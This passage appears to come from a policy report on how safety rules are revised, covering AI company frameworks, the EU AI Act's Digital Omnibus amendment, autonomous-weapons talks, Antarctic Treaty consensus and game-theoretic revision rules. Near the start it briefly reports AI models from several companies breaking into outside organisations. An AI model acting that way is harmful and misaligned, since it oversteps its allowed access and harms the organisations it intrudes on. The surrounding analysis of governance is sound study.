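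Competition explains what AI companies have promised better than it explains what they have done. In August, Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. In November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic also acted unilaterally by delaying the training of its latest model. Investors didn't seem to mind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

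The idea that incidents lead companies to change their rules fits OpenAI's tightening in August well, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's revisions. The latest of these took effect on 8 July, before Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Amodei also denied that an incident had prompted the November delay. Google and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their models in August and September. Comparing what all four companies then did to their written rules would be a better test of how much incidents matter than OpenAI's case alone.

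Timing also seems to matter, because companies tend to revise a rule when it is about to apply. Anthropic dropped the promise about ASL-4 tests two months before its first ASL-3 model, and narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements in the month it first used them. It gave up the pause commitment as its models approached the threshold for automating research. OpenAI started its rewrite when Astra approached the Critical level. Companies may want to escape a rule once it becomes burdensome, or they may only discover what is wrong with it when they try to use it. The first explanation would lead mostly to loosening, and Anthropic loosened its rules in all three cases. But OpenAI made its requirements stricter in the same situation, just after an incident that had embarrassed it.

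By the end of 2026, both companies' written promises depended on what their rivals did, and both companies were acting more cautiously than those promises required. Fear of lock-in could help explain this, because a company can end a pause without loosening a written rule. OpenAI's rewritten framework will be a useful test. If it includes the monitoring, the safety cases and the ban on live internet access during training, the company could drop them later only by openly loosening its rules.

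## How do governments revise rules that several of them must approve?

Governments that share a rule need each other's consent to change it, whereas the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite most of their safety rules without asking an outsider. Whether governments consent depends heavily on what happens if they don't agree. In 2026 the European Union amended its AI law days before strict duties would have started automatically. In talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that November, failure would have left every army free to continue as before, and governments agreed only to keep working on rules for another two years. The countries that govern Antarctica also decide by consensus, and researchers can use their records to compare hundreds of proposals.

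### Who had to agree to change the AI Act

The AI Act's duties start in stages. Many of the most demanding apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring staff or running critical infrastructure. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, and a year later for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

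Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a change to the Act. The European Parliament then has to approve a text by majority vote. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, also has to approve it, by a qualified majority of at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population between them, so they could block a law with any fourth state.

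Parliament and the Council each hold a veto, although no single member of either does. The Commission is a weaker proposer than the school superintendent in Romer and Rosenthal's theory, because Parliament and the Council can rewrite its proposals. It still has some influence over the final text, since the Council generally needs unanimity to adopt changes that the Commission opposes.

The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the changes Parliament adopted on 26 March. By 8 May, negotiators had a draft agreement, which the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets beside the three institutions' positions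 in a 228-page table. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone duties would have started.

The process took just over eight months. The original Act took about three years, from its proposal in 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024.

### What each side gained

The table compares the main results with what would have applied if the negotiations had failed. The entries follow the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

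| Subject | Without an agreement | With the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties start 2 August 2026 | Duties start 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start 2 August 2027 | Duties start 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias | Only for high-risk systems, where strictly necessary | For other AI too, where strictly necessary |
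| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Ban on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |

Companies gained the most from the later dates. Member states also got another year to set up "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Machinery makers escaped the Act's direct high-risk duties, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

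Parliament gained the new bans. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that Parliament introduced them during the negotiations and that they were not in the Commission's proposal. The Commission gained powers for its AI Office, which alone now supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of competition regulators. They include penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day that an infringement continues. The article adds that the Act's rules for general-purpose models themselves kept their original timetable.

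The postponement will have some permanent effects. The high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when the duties take effect, unless its maker significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 will stay exempt until it is significantly redesigned, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from its first day on sale. The maker can also keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

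The amendment softened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act, describes the amendment as rolling back nothing that was already in force, which is nearly right but leaves out this change.

### How much the deadline explains

When the legislators voted, the high-risk duties were law but did not yet apply, so the default was stricter than the status quo. A default of this kind broke the council's gridlock in an earlier example, but it can also produce a postponement. Suppose conditions are calm and the rule is 4, but an earlier decision will raise it to 8 on a fixed date. The Trustee wants 6, so she likes 4 and 8 equally and will accept a proposal to stay at 4. The Developer can therefore get a postponement even though the Trustee thinks 4 is too lax. If the rule were due to rise only to 7,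 she would accept nothing below 5.

As with Romer and Rosenthal's old bridge, people accept more proposals when the default is worse. The high-risk duties looked worse as the date approached because much of what companies needed to comply did not exist. Technical standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities meant to enforce the duties. Even a legislator who wanted strict duties might have preferred good ones in 2027 to a confused start in 2026.

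The deadline explains the amendment's speed well. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that legislators fast-tracked it because industry and member states worried that companies and regulators weren't ready. An EU law normally enters into force twenty days after publication. This one took three days because, according to its text, the deadline was approaching. With the usual twenty days, it would have come into force eleven days too late.

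The deadline only partly explains the terms. On two subjects, an existing rule would have stayed in place without a deal, so members who liked that rule could keep it by refusing to agree. The Commission got less than it proposed on both. It wanted to abolish companies' duty to train their staff, but Parliament and the Council kept a softer version, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes. It also wanted to let companies use sensitive data wherever this was "necessary" to detect bias, but the legislators restored "strictly necessary". The postponement passed, and without it a stricter rule would have applied within weeks. The theory predicts this pattern, but with so few examples, legislators may simply have cared more about training and privacy.

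The deadline explains other terms less well. The duties for AI in products were delayed by twelve months even though they were still a year away. Nor does the deadline explain the new bans. Parliament may have demanded them in return for accepting the delay, but that would make sense only if the Commission or enough governments had been reluctant to accept the bans, and there is no clear sign that they were. The bans may just have been popular at a time when there was a bill they could be added to.

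It is also possible that most legislators wanted looser rules and would have passed the same amendment without a deadline, only later. On the day it proposed the AI amendment, the Commission also proposed a second regulation on digital rules, which did not face the August deadline. Comparing how fast the two moved and how much each changed would test the deadline's effect better than studying the AI amendment alone.

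Governments had also helped create the default they then voted to avoid. The amendment gives the late establishment of national authorities as one reason for moving the dates, and member states were responsible for setting up those authorities. OpenAI's employees changed the default in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a government can change it by being slow to prepare. Even without bad intent, a scheduled tightening is less secure than it looks when the people who must prepare for it can also vote to postpone it. The same thing could happen in December 2027. Companies that expect another delay have less reason to get ready, and the more companies think this way, the stronger the case for a delay will be.

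Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment from the other direction. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. Her description of the changes seems largely right, whether or not one shares her view of the Act. People who disagree about how strict a duty should be can still agree to postpone it, but the legislators will return to that disagreement with a different default.

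### Autonomous weapons, where any state can block

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states use a *consensus rule*, under which a decision passes if no state formally objects. They have been discussing weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike for more than a decade.

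In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. They affirmed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because a machine can't be held to account. They also agreed that states should check whether a new weapon would be legal and guard against terrorists acquiring it, and that any new measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

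The eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons mostly restate duties that states already had. They are not legally binding and don't specify how much human control is enough, so a state could accept all of them without giving up any weapons. Supporters of a treaty wanted to build on them with specific bans and limits.

The treaty's review conference in November 2026 was an opportunity to begin negotiations. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other states formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, while the United States, Russia and Israel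 opposed the idea.

Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates argued for hours overnight about a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

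The conference failed to turn agreed principles into firmer rules, but it did not repeal or loosen anything. The 2019 principles and the laws of war still apply.

The objectors in Geneva had little to lose if the talks failed. Governments would have kept the same law as before, with no new restrictions on their weapons, whereas in the EU, failing to agree would have brought difficult new duties within days. A state that thinks it is ahead in autonomous weapons may even gain from each year without a treaty. Such a state has as little reason to bargain as the Developer does when conditions are calm and the council's rule is already 2.

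The voting rule made a visible difference. In October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross counted 163 states in support. A month later, many of the same governments could not get a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because objectors in Geneva could block it. The comparison is imperfect because General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and some governments may have voted yes for that reason.

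If failure does the objectors so little harm, they must have had some other reason to accept even a two-year mandate. They may have accepted it because they gave up almost nothing, since any state can still block a binding protocol in 2028. They may also have accepted it because the supporters could negotiate elsewhere. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the framework, where they would not need the consent of all 128 members.

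Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions outside the consensus framework. Those treaties contain much stronger bans than the objectors would have accepted, but the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined either of them. The threat to leave the framework therefore works only on a state that cares about being left out of the new treaty. Such a state might worry about its reputation, or that its allies could no longer take part in operations that use its weapons.

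### How a proposal can pass without much support

Consensus decisions leave little evidence of what members wanted, because the minutes look the same whether everybody likes a decision or most members merely put up with it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) examines this problem in the Antarctic Treaty, under which each government with decision-making rights can block a proposal at the annual meetings.

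In their model, a member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes if nobody vetoes. A member's response depends on how much it favours the proposal, written as *h*, which is negative if it is opposed. Supporting or vetoing in public has a disadvantage for the member, and vetoing has an additional one. The member benefits when the meeting reaches a decision, but loses that benefit if it vetoes. The others may also cooperate less in future with a member that vetoes.

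The next table uses the study's illustrative values. Taking a public position reduces a government's payoff by 0.5, a veto reduces it by another 0.25, and any decision adds 0.5. Compared with standing aside, supporting is then worth *h* − 0.5, and vetoing is worth −*h* − 1.25, before subtracting any loss of future cooperation.

| *h* | Value of supporting | Value of vetoing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
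| 1 | 0.5 | −2.25 | Supports |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.55 | Stands aside |
| −1 | −1.5 | −0.25 | Stands aside |
| −2 | −2.5 | 0.75 | Vetoes, unless it would lose at least 0.75 in future cooperation |

Suppose a meeting has one member of each kind, and the member of the last kind would lose 1 unit of future cooperation by vetoing. The proposal passes by consensus with one supporter, although the members' values of *h* have a negative sum.

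The proposer can also ask for less. Each member has a largest demand that it will let pass, and the lowest of these limits applies to the whole meeting, however many members are opposed. For example, a member might lose 1 for each unit of demand, gain 0.2 from any decision, lose 0.1 by vetoing and have 0.3 of future cooperation at stake. It will let through a demand of up to 0.6. If its relations with the others break down and it no longer expects anything from them, its limit falls to 0.3, and no larger demand can pass even if every other member would accept it.

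The Geneva compromise looks like a case of a proposer asking for less. The supporters first asked for negotiations on a binding treaty but settled for a text that left its legal status open, and Russia and the others did not block it.

Being able to ask for less can keep members from reaching a more demanding agreement. Suppose two members take turns proposing, each proposal gives the proposer as much as it takes from the other member, and a member loses 0.5 by vetoing. A member will always accept a demand of up to 0.5. If a veto would end all serious cooperation forever, it will accept more, because it wants its own turn to propose. If it values each round at 80% of the one before, its limit rises to 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. But after a veto, the proposer would do better to ask for 0.5 than to carry out the threat to end cooperation and get nothing. The other member knows this, so it doesn't take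 the threat seriously. The members can still agree on 0.5, but they can't reach the more demanding agreement unless something prevents them from settling for the modest one.

A record of vetoes can be misleading too, because one state's objection can hide several others. In a variant of the model, an opponent cares only about whether the proposal passes, so it would rather have another member take the blame for blocking it. If a state would lose 10 units from passage and 2 from a public veto, it should veto only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that nobody else will. Russia's objections in Geneva may have spared other opponents from making their own, so the talks might still fail if Russia changed its mind.

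van Elteren and Kleshnina also simulated pairs of simple learning programs that took turns proposing. In one setting, after two million rounds, the programs agreed 95% of the time. Yet in only 0.3% of the pairs had both settled on rules that neither could gain by departing from, including in disputes that rarely arose. With more optimistic starting assumptions, they agreed 77% of the time, and nearly 40% of the pairs passed this test. The settings do not come from any real institution, so the percentages say little about treaties. They do show that frequent agreement can coexist with rules that would fail in a serious dispute.

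### What happened to 366 Antarctic proposals

Governments submitted 1,595 working papers to the Antarctic meetings from 1991 to 2025. van Elteren and Kleshnina selected those whose titles proposed to revise an existing arrangement or create a new one. After checking the outcomes, they were left with 366.

| Outcome at the meeting where it was submitted | Revisions | New proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted as a formal instrument | 220 (80%) | 34 (38%) |
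| Agreed without a formal instrument | 11 (4%) | 22 (24%) |
| Noted | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Deferred or referred elsewhere | 37 (13%) | 27 (30%) |
| Not agreed | 6 (2%) | 6 (7%) |
| Total | 276 | 90 |

Members rarely rejected a proposal. When a new proposal did not become a formal instrument, they had usually postponed it or settled for something weaker.

One explanation from the model is that a revision often asks for only a little more than members have already accepted, so it is more likely to stay below everyone's limit. The old arrangement also usually stays in force if a revision fails, whereas the failure of a new proposal leaves no new protection, which suits any member that did not want it.

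In 2022, all but one member of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee supported giving emperor penguins special protection, but the species still did not have it in 2026. In 2025, the treaty meeting adopted a revised management plan for a single colony. China co-sponsored that plan while continuing to oppose protection for the whole species.

Scaling back proposals has had mixed results. When China and Russia objected in 2022 to merging and expanding two protected areas, the United States kept the merger but dropped the expansion, and the plan passed. Supporters of a marine reserve off East Antarctica cut their proposal from seven areas to three, but after more than a decade the proposal was still a draft.

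### Which proposals are in the sample

The gap of 42 percentage points between revisions and new proposals overstates how much easier it is to change an existing rule. Many revisions are routine, such as scheduled updates to management plans for protected sites, and some may change little. When van Elteren and Kleshnina compared papers with similar dates, subjects and routes through the meeting, the gap fell to 28 points, with a 95% interval of 17 to 41.

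Site plans don't account for the whole gap. Among papers on other subjects, revisions still did better by about 25 points, although the interval runs from 3 to 51. But those papers may also include minor updates.

Unlike new proposals, revisions concern subjects on which governments have already agreed once. A subject on which they can't agree may produce only failed new proposals, while an easier one can produce several successful revisions, one each time the arrangement comes up for review.

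Proposals that nobody submitted are a bigger problem, since a government that expects a veto may not bother to write one. If governments had held back 60 new proposals that would all have failed, counting them would cut the success rate of new proposals from 38% to 23% and widen the gap between new proposals and revisions. But if they had also held back 100 revisions that would have failed, the success rate of revisions would fall from 80% to 59%, and the gap would be smaller than the one in the table. Nobody knows either number, so it isn't clear which way the missing proposals bias the result.

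The gap also shrinks with time. Among papers that sought a formal instrument and had a known later history, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals succeeded within two meetings. The adjusted difference was 10 percentage points, and two other ways of matching papers to outcomes gave differences small enough to be due to chance. So the study gives fairly good evidence that new proposals take longer, but much weaker evidence that they are more likely to fail eventually. The researchers relied partly on AI models to classify the records and noticed the pattern before measuring it, so a test on another treaty would be valuable.

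The comparison does not separate revisions that tighten a rule from those that loosen it, and for an AI safety rule that distinction matters more than the overall success rate. Governments revised the AI Act much faster than they first agreed on it, which fits the Antarctic pattern, but the revision mainly delayed the Act's strictest duties. If revisions pass easily because they require little of governments, a weak first treaty on AI could be a useful start, but governments might also make small changes to it for years without ever adding the protection its supporters wanted most.

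Governments can also stop being willing to stand aside. In a sample of statements from the Antarctic meetings, the share of Russia's statements that expressed disagreement rose from 7% to 44% after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, while the share for other countries barely changed. This would be consistent with Russia valuing future cooperation less, but van Elteren and Kleshnina do not claim that as the cause. Some of the statements were reservations about proposals that passed anyway.

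A rule may not take effect even after it is adopted. The Antarctic meetings adopted measures on insurance for tourism in 2004, on liability for environmental damage in 2005 and on landing cruise passengers in 2009. All three were meant to be binding, but governments must also approve each one at home, and none has entered into force. A government that did not block a measure at the meeting can still delay it later by failing to approve it. Nobody has yet tested whether that is why these three have not entered into force.

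## Which revision rules let needed changes through and stop harmful ones?

A committee that revises a safety rule can fail to make a change that people need, or make one that leaves them less safe. Giving another member a veto makes the second mistake rarer and the first more common. The revision rules below are meant to reduce one mistake without increasing the other as much. Some change what applies when the members can't agree, and others change whose agreement they need.

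### Rules that expire

A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a set date unless the committee renews it. Every member keeps a veto, but a veto at the renewal vote lets the rule expire instead of keeping it in place.

After the council's incident, the rule was 4 and the Developer wanted 5, but it expected to want 2 again once calm returned. If it gave the future a weight *w* above 1, it refused any permanent tightening. Now the Trustee proposes 6, with a clause that restores the old rule of 4 when the emergency ends. The later rule will be 4 whether the Developer votes yes or no, so its later loss is 2*w* either way. Its loss today is also the same, because 4 and 6 are both 1 away from 5. The Developer therefore accepts 6, however much it cares about the future.

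The clause helps the Trustee only when *w* is above 1 and the alternative is no tightening at all. If *w* is 1 or less and she weighs the future as the Developer does, she could have had a permanent rule of (6 + 4*w*)/(1 + *w*), and her total loss is 3 + 2*w* under either that rule or the temporary 6. At *w* = 0.5, for instance, she loses 4 with either a permanent rule of 5.33 or a temporary rule of 6. The Expert, who wants 7 in the emergency and 4 afterwards, gains from the clause whether or not the Trustee does.

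The drawback is that a member who prefers the old rule can wait for the temporary one to expire. Suppose the incident justifies some of the alarm, and every member's preferred level ends up 1 higher than it was before the incident. The Developer now wants 3 and the Trustee 7. A permanent rule of 6 would survive, because the Trustee would veto any loosening. A temporary rule of 6 can't be renewed without the Developer's vote, and the Developer already finds 4 too strict. The rule therefore falls back to 4, although three of the five members want something stricter.

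The United States lost its rules for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists in much this way. The programme covered about 3,200 sites, and its legal authority ran out in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. A single senator, who could not have repealed the programme alone, objected to passing the extension by unanimous consent, and the Senate did not find time for an ordinary vote. A year later the programme was still not running.

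When the chemical rules expired, nothing replaced them, which is worse for safety than returning to the previous rule. A committee can also make a loosening temporary, so that the stricter rule returns when it expires. That protects people only if the members don't keep postponing the stricter rule's return, as EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

An expiry date is also only a rough guess at when an emergency will end. If the clause expires while the council is still alarmed, the members have to bargain again, and a Developer that writes the renewal gets 5 instead of 6.

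### Rules that nobody will want to keep

Members can make a rule temporary without setting an end date by choosing one that they will all later want to repeal. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, explain why two veto holders might do this on purpose. In their model, the veto holders can leave things as they are, adopt an efficient measure, or adopt an inefficient one that both always like less than the efficient one. If they voted only once, they would never choose the inefficient measure.

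Suppose the Developer and the Trustee can respond to an incident either with targeted tests or by delaying every new model. The invented values below show how much each party gains or loses per period from each response, compared with doing nothing.

| Measure | Trustee, emergency | Trustee, calm | Developer, emergency | Developer, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted tests | 12 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
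| Blanket delay | 8 | −2 | 3 | −7 |

They vote now, during the emergency, and again in the next period, which has an 80% chance of being calm. Each is equally likely to write the second proposal. If the emergency continues, they will adopt the tests whatever they decide now, so the Developer needs to consider only what happens if the next period is calm.

The Developer refuses the tests. They would bring it 4 today, but in calm the Trustee would still like them and veto their repeal, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The delay brings the Developer only 3 today, but in calm the Trustee wants to end the delay too. If the Developer writes the proposal then, it proposes to drop the delay and the Trustee agrees. If the Trustee writes the proposal, she replaces the delay with the tests, and the Developer agrees because the tests are slightly less bad. The Developer's expected later loss from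 the delay is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 it gains today, so it votes for the delay. Both members end up better off than if the tests had been the only measure on offer.

This works only if the Trustee dislikes the delay enough to give it up in calm conditions and the Developer doesn't mind it too much in an emergency. In the version of the model where voting continues indefinitely, Austen-Smith and colleagues find that members use inefficient measures when their views are moderately far apart and conditions change often. Members who nearly agree don't need such measures because they can trust each other to repeal an efficient rule. If members are very far apart, inefficiency wouldn't help because they would rarely agree to repeal even a bad rule.

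American climate policy is one of their examples. Republicans in Congress blocked a market-based policy on carbon emissions, and in 2015 the Obama administration regulated power plants directly, which most economists consider a more expensive way to cut emissions. The next administration began repealing the regulations. The conservative commentator Jim Manzi had warned in 2008 that a carbon tax would probably be "a one-way door". But the Obama administration had made its rules without a vote in Congress, so its successor could undo them without one. That may explain the attempted repeal better than the regulations' inefficiency does.

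Another of the paper's examples is the Dodd–Frank Act, the complicated law that followed the financial crisis of 2008. In 2017 the House voted 233 to 186 to undo large parts of it. But the Senate never passed the bill, and most of Dodd–Frank is still law. Even an inefficient rule can acquire defenders. A large AI company might come to like a blanket delay that hurts its smaller rivals more, and the council would then be stuck with a rule it had chosen for its inefficiency.

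The Trustee could also undermine the bargain by insisting that she will replace the delay only with the tests. If the Developer believes her, it may refuse the delay. A sunset clause would address the same fear with less waste, but the members would have to vote on a date chosen in advance, whether or not anything had changed. With an inefficient rule, they need to vote again only when they want to repeal it.

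### Easier to tighten than to loosen

Suppose any three council members can tighten the rule, while loosening it still takes three votes, including the Developer's and the Trustee's. The Developer's veto no longer helps the Developer, because it can only block loosening, and nobody on the council wants looser rules than the Developer does.

The next table compares this council with some alternatives. The rule starts at 4, members vote once in the emergency and once in calm, and both periods count equally. The Trustee writes every proposal, and all members look ahead. Without a council, the Developer sets its own rule.

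| Arrangement | Rule in the emergency | Rule in calm | Developer's loss | Trustee's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No council | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Both vetoes apply to every change | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Four votes to tighten, both vetoes to loosen | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Three votes to tighten, both vetoes to loosen | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

When tightening takes three votes, the Trustee wants to set the rule at 9 in the emergency, and an Expert who ignored the future would vote for it. An Expert who looks ahead accepts nothing above 8, because she knows the Trustee will hold the rule at 6 afterwards. Making a rule hard to loosen therefore makes even moderate members a little less willing to tighten it.

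The bigger problem is persuading the Developer to join the council in the first place. Suppose a shared rule is worth 5 to the Developer because it also restrains competitors. The Developer would join a council in which both vetoes apply to every change, since it would lose only 3 there. It would stay out of a council that can tighten the rule with three votes, where it would lose 7. The Trustee would then lose 8, compared with 5 in the council where both vetoes always apply. If she accepts a four-vote requirement for tightening, the Developer is just willing to join, and she loses only 3.

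American law on household appliances has a ratchet of this kind. The Department of Energy can raise the minimum efficiency of a product but can't lower it, so loosening a standard takes an act of Congress. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to lower the requirement to 20%, but in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the administration had no power to do so.

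The same protection would have applied if the 30% standard had been a mistake. This drawback is more serious for AI, where a committee often has to write a rule before it knows whether the required test measures anything useful. The committee may respond by writing a weak rule, since it can strengthen the rule later.

### Promises that depend on what happens

Safety frameworks contain many *if-then commitments*, which are promises to do a particular thing if a particular condition arises. The council could try to remove the fear of being stuck by making one, for example by agreeing in advance that the rule will rise to 5 after an incident and return to 4 once things are calm again. But Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016) show in *Collective Commitment* that agreeing on such a plan can be as hard as the original problem, even if everyone is certain to keep to it.

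An earlier version, Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2015), *Collective Commitment*, uses the Rome metro as an example. Rome had only two metro lines at the time, and officials complained that work had to stop whenever diggers uncovered ancient treasures. Suppose the voters form three equal groups, there is an even chance of finding ruins, and not digging is worth 0 to everybody.

| Group | Metro finished | Ruins preserved instead | Dig, and preserve any ruins |
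|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

If the diggers find ruins, B and C will vote to preserve them. A and C foresee this and vote against digging, for opposite reasons. A and B would both be happier with a promise to finish the metro whatever turns up than with no metro. But C can then offer B a promise to preserve any ruins, which they both prefer. A and C prefer not digging to that promise, so the vote returns to not digging. Whenever one majority agrees on a plan, another majority would replace it.

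Roessler and colleagues prove that this is a general problem under a condition they call *power consistency*: whoever could decide a later step also decides between two plans that differ only in that step. Any plan that would beat what the group would do without one contains a step that the people in charge at that point would rather not take. They prefer a plan with that step changed, and power consistency lets them get it. Changing one such step after another leads back to what the group would do without a plan, so the winning plan is always part of a cycle in which each option loses to another.

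The council has the same difficulty with vetoes. Suppose, for simplicity, that it chooses only between 4 and 5, with *w* = 3. If the rule stays at 4 throughout, the Developer loses 7 and the Trustee 11. Under a plan to use 5 now and 4 later, they lose 6 and 10, so both gain. But the Trustee would lose only 7 with 5 in both periods. If she has the same veto over the second half of the plan as she would have over a later vote, she will insist on keeping 5. The Developer would then lose 9, and so prefers to leave the rule at 4.

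The plan therefore works only if the Trustee gives up part of her power when she signs it. A sunset clause does this because the rule returns to 4 without her vote. If the preamble only said "we intend to return to 4", she could still block the return.

A group can also get round the problem by restricting which plans it will consider. Roessler and colleagues study a version of Fernandez and Rodrik's reform problem, in which one of three equal groups will gain and nobody knows in advance which. If the winner gains 9 in each of two periods, the others lose 1 in each, and every group loses 4 once at the start, then keeping the reform for both periods is worth about 0.7 to each group on average. Without a commitment, the two losing groups will end the reform after one period, which makes it worth about −1.7 on average, so nobody starts it. Every group would be better off on average with a promise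 to keep the reform, but groups 2 and 3 would prefer a promise to keep it unless group 1 is the winner, and further bargains of this kind lead back to no reform. If the voters allow only plans that treat all groups alike, these bargains are ruled out and the promise to keep the reform wins the vote.

All this assumes that a commitment holds once a group has made it. Anthropic's promise to pause was also an if-then commitment, and it failed because the people who made it could withdraw it. Somebody must also decide whether the condition has been met. Austen-Smith and colleagues think politicians rarely write such contracts because no neutral party can verify this. The members of an AI committee could have the same trouble agreeing that an emergency is over.

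### Silence as consent

In a treaty with a hundred parties, many governments neither support nor oppose a change and never get round to approving it, as may have happened with the Antarctic measures. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had this problem in the 1960s. Amendments to its early conventions took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted them. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none of those amendments received enough acceptances.

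The agency then switched to *tacit acceptance*, under which an amendment that the parties have adopted takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object. For MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, IMO explains that two thirds of the parties present and voting must first adopt the amendment. It then counts as accepted after at least ten months, unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties with half the world's merchant tonnage. It enters into force six months later and binds every party except those that objected.

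The part of MARPOL on air pollution has 108 parties. Suppose 60 of them accept an amendment, 10 object and 38 do nothing. The amendment fails under the old procedure, which requires 72 acceptances, but passes under tacit acceptance, because blocking it takes 36 objections. IMO says amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

Tacit acceptance works well when most governments don't care much. In April 2025 the agency's environment committee approved a *Net-Zero Framework*, which would set a fuel standard for large ships and charge them for emissions above certain limits. The United States opposed it and threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge. At the October meeting that was supposed to adopt the framework, some governments proposed that it take effect only after parties had explicitly accepted it. *The what, why and what's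 next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by the shipping association BIMCO, calls this crucial. The text contained fixed dates, so a slow and uncertain approval could have left ships facing requirements whose starting dates had already passed.

The governments never voted on which procedure to use, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed 57 to 49, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Opponents needed only a simple majority to postpone the decision, but supporters would have needed about 71 of those 106 votes to adopt the framework. Tacit acceptance begins after adoption, so it could not help supporters get the framework adopted.

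Governments tried again in December 2026. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the closing session approved a text weaker than the 2025 measures, but governments did not adopt it. They put off until 2027 the choice between the charge on shipping emissions and an alternative, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). In *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), the World Resources Institute blames a handful of countries and says that most supported the core design.

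For an AI treaty, tacit acceptance would be useful for updating technical details, such as which tests count as adequate. A new limit on what the leading AI powers may build would be more like the shipping charge, because those governments would notice it well before their silence could count as consent. If one of them objected in time, the limit would not apply to it, which could defeat the purpose.

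### Majorities that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can also bind a dissenting minority. Its parties can make "adjustments" to the timetable for phasing out a chemical the treaty already covers. They are supposed to try for consensus first. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, and no government has to ratify it.

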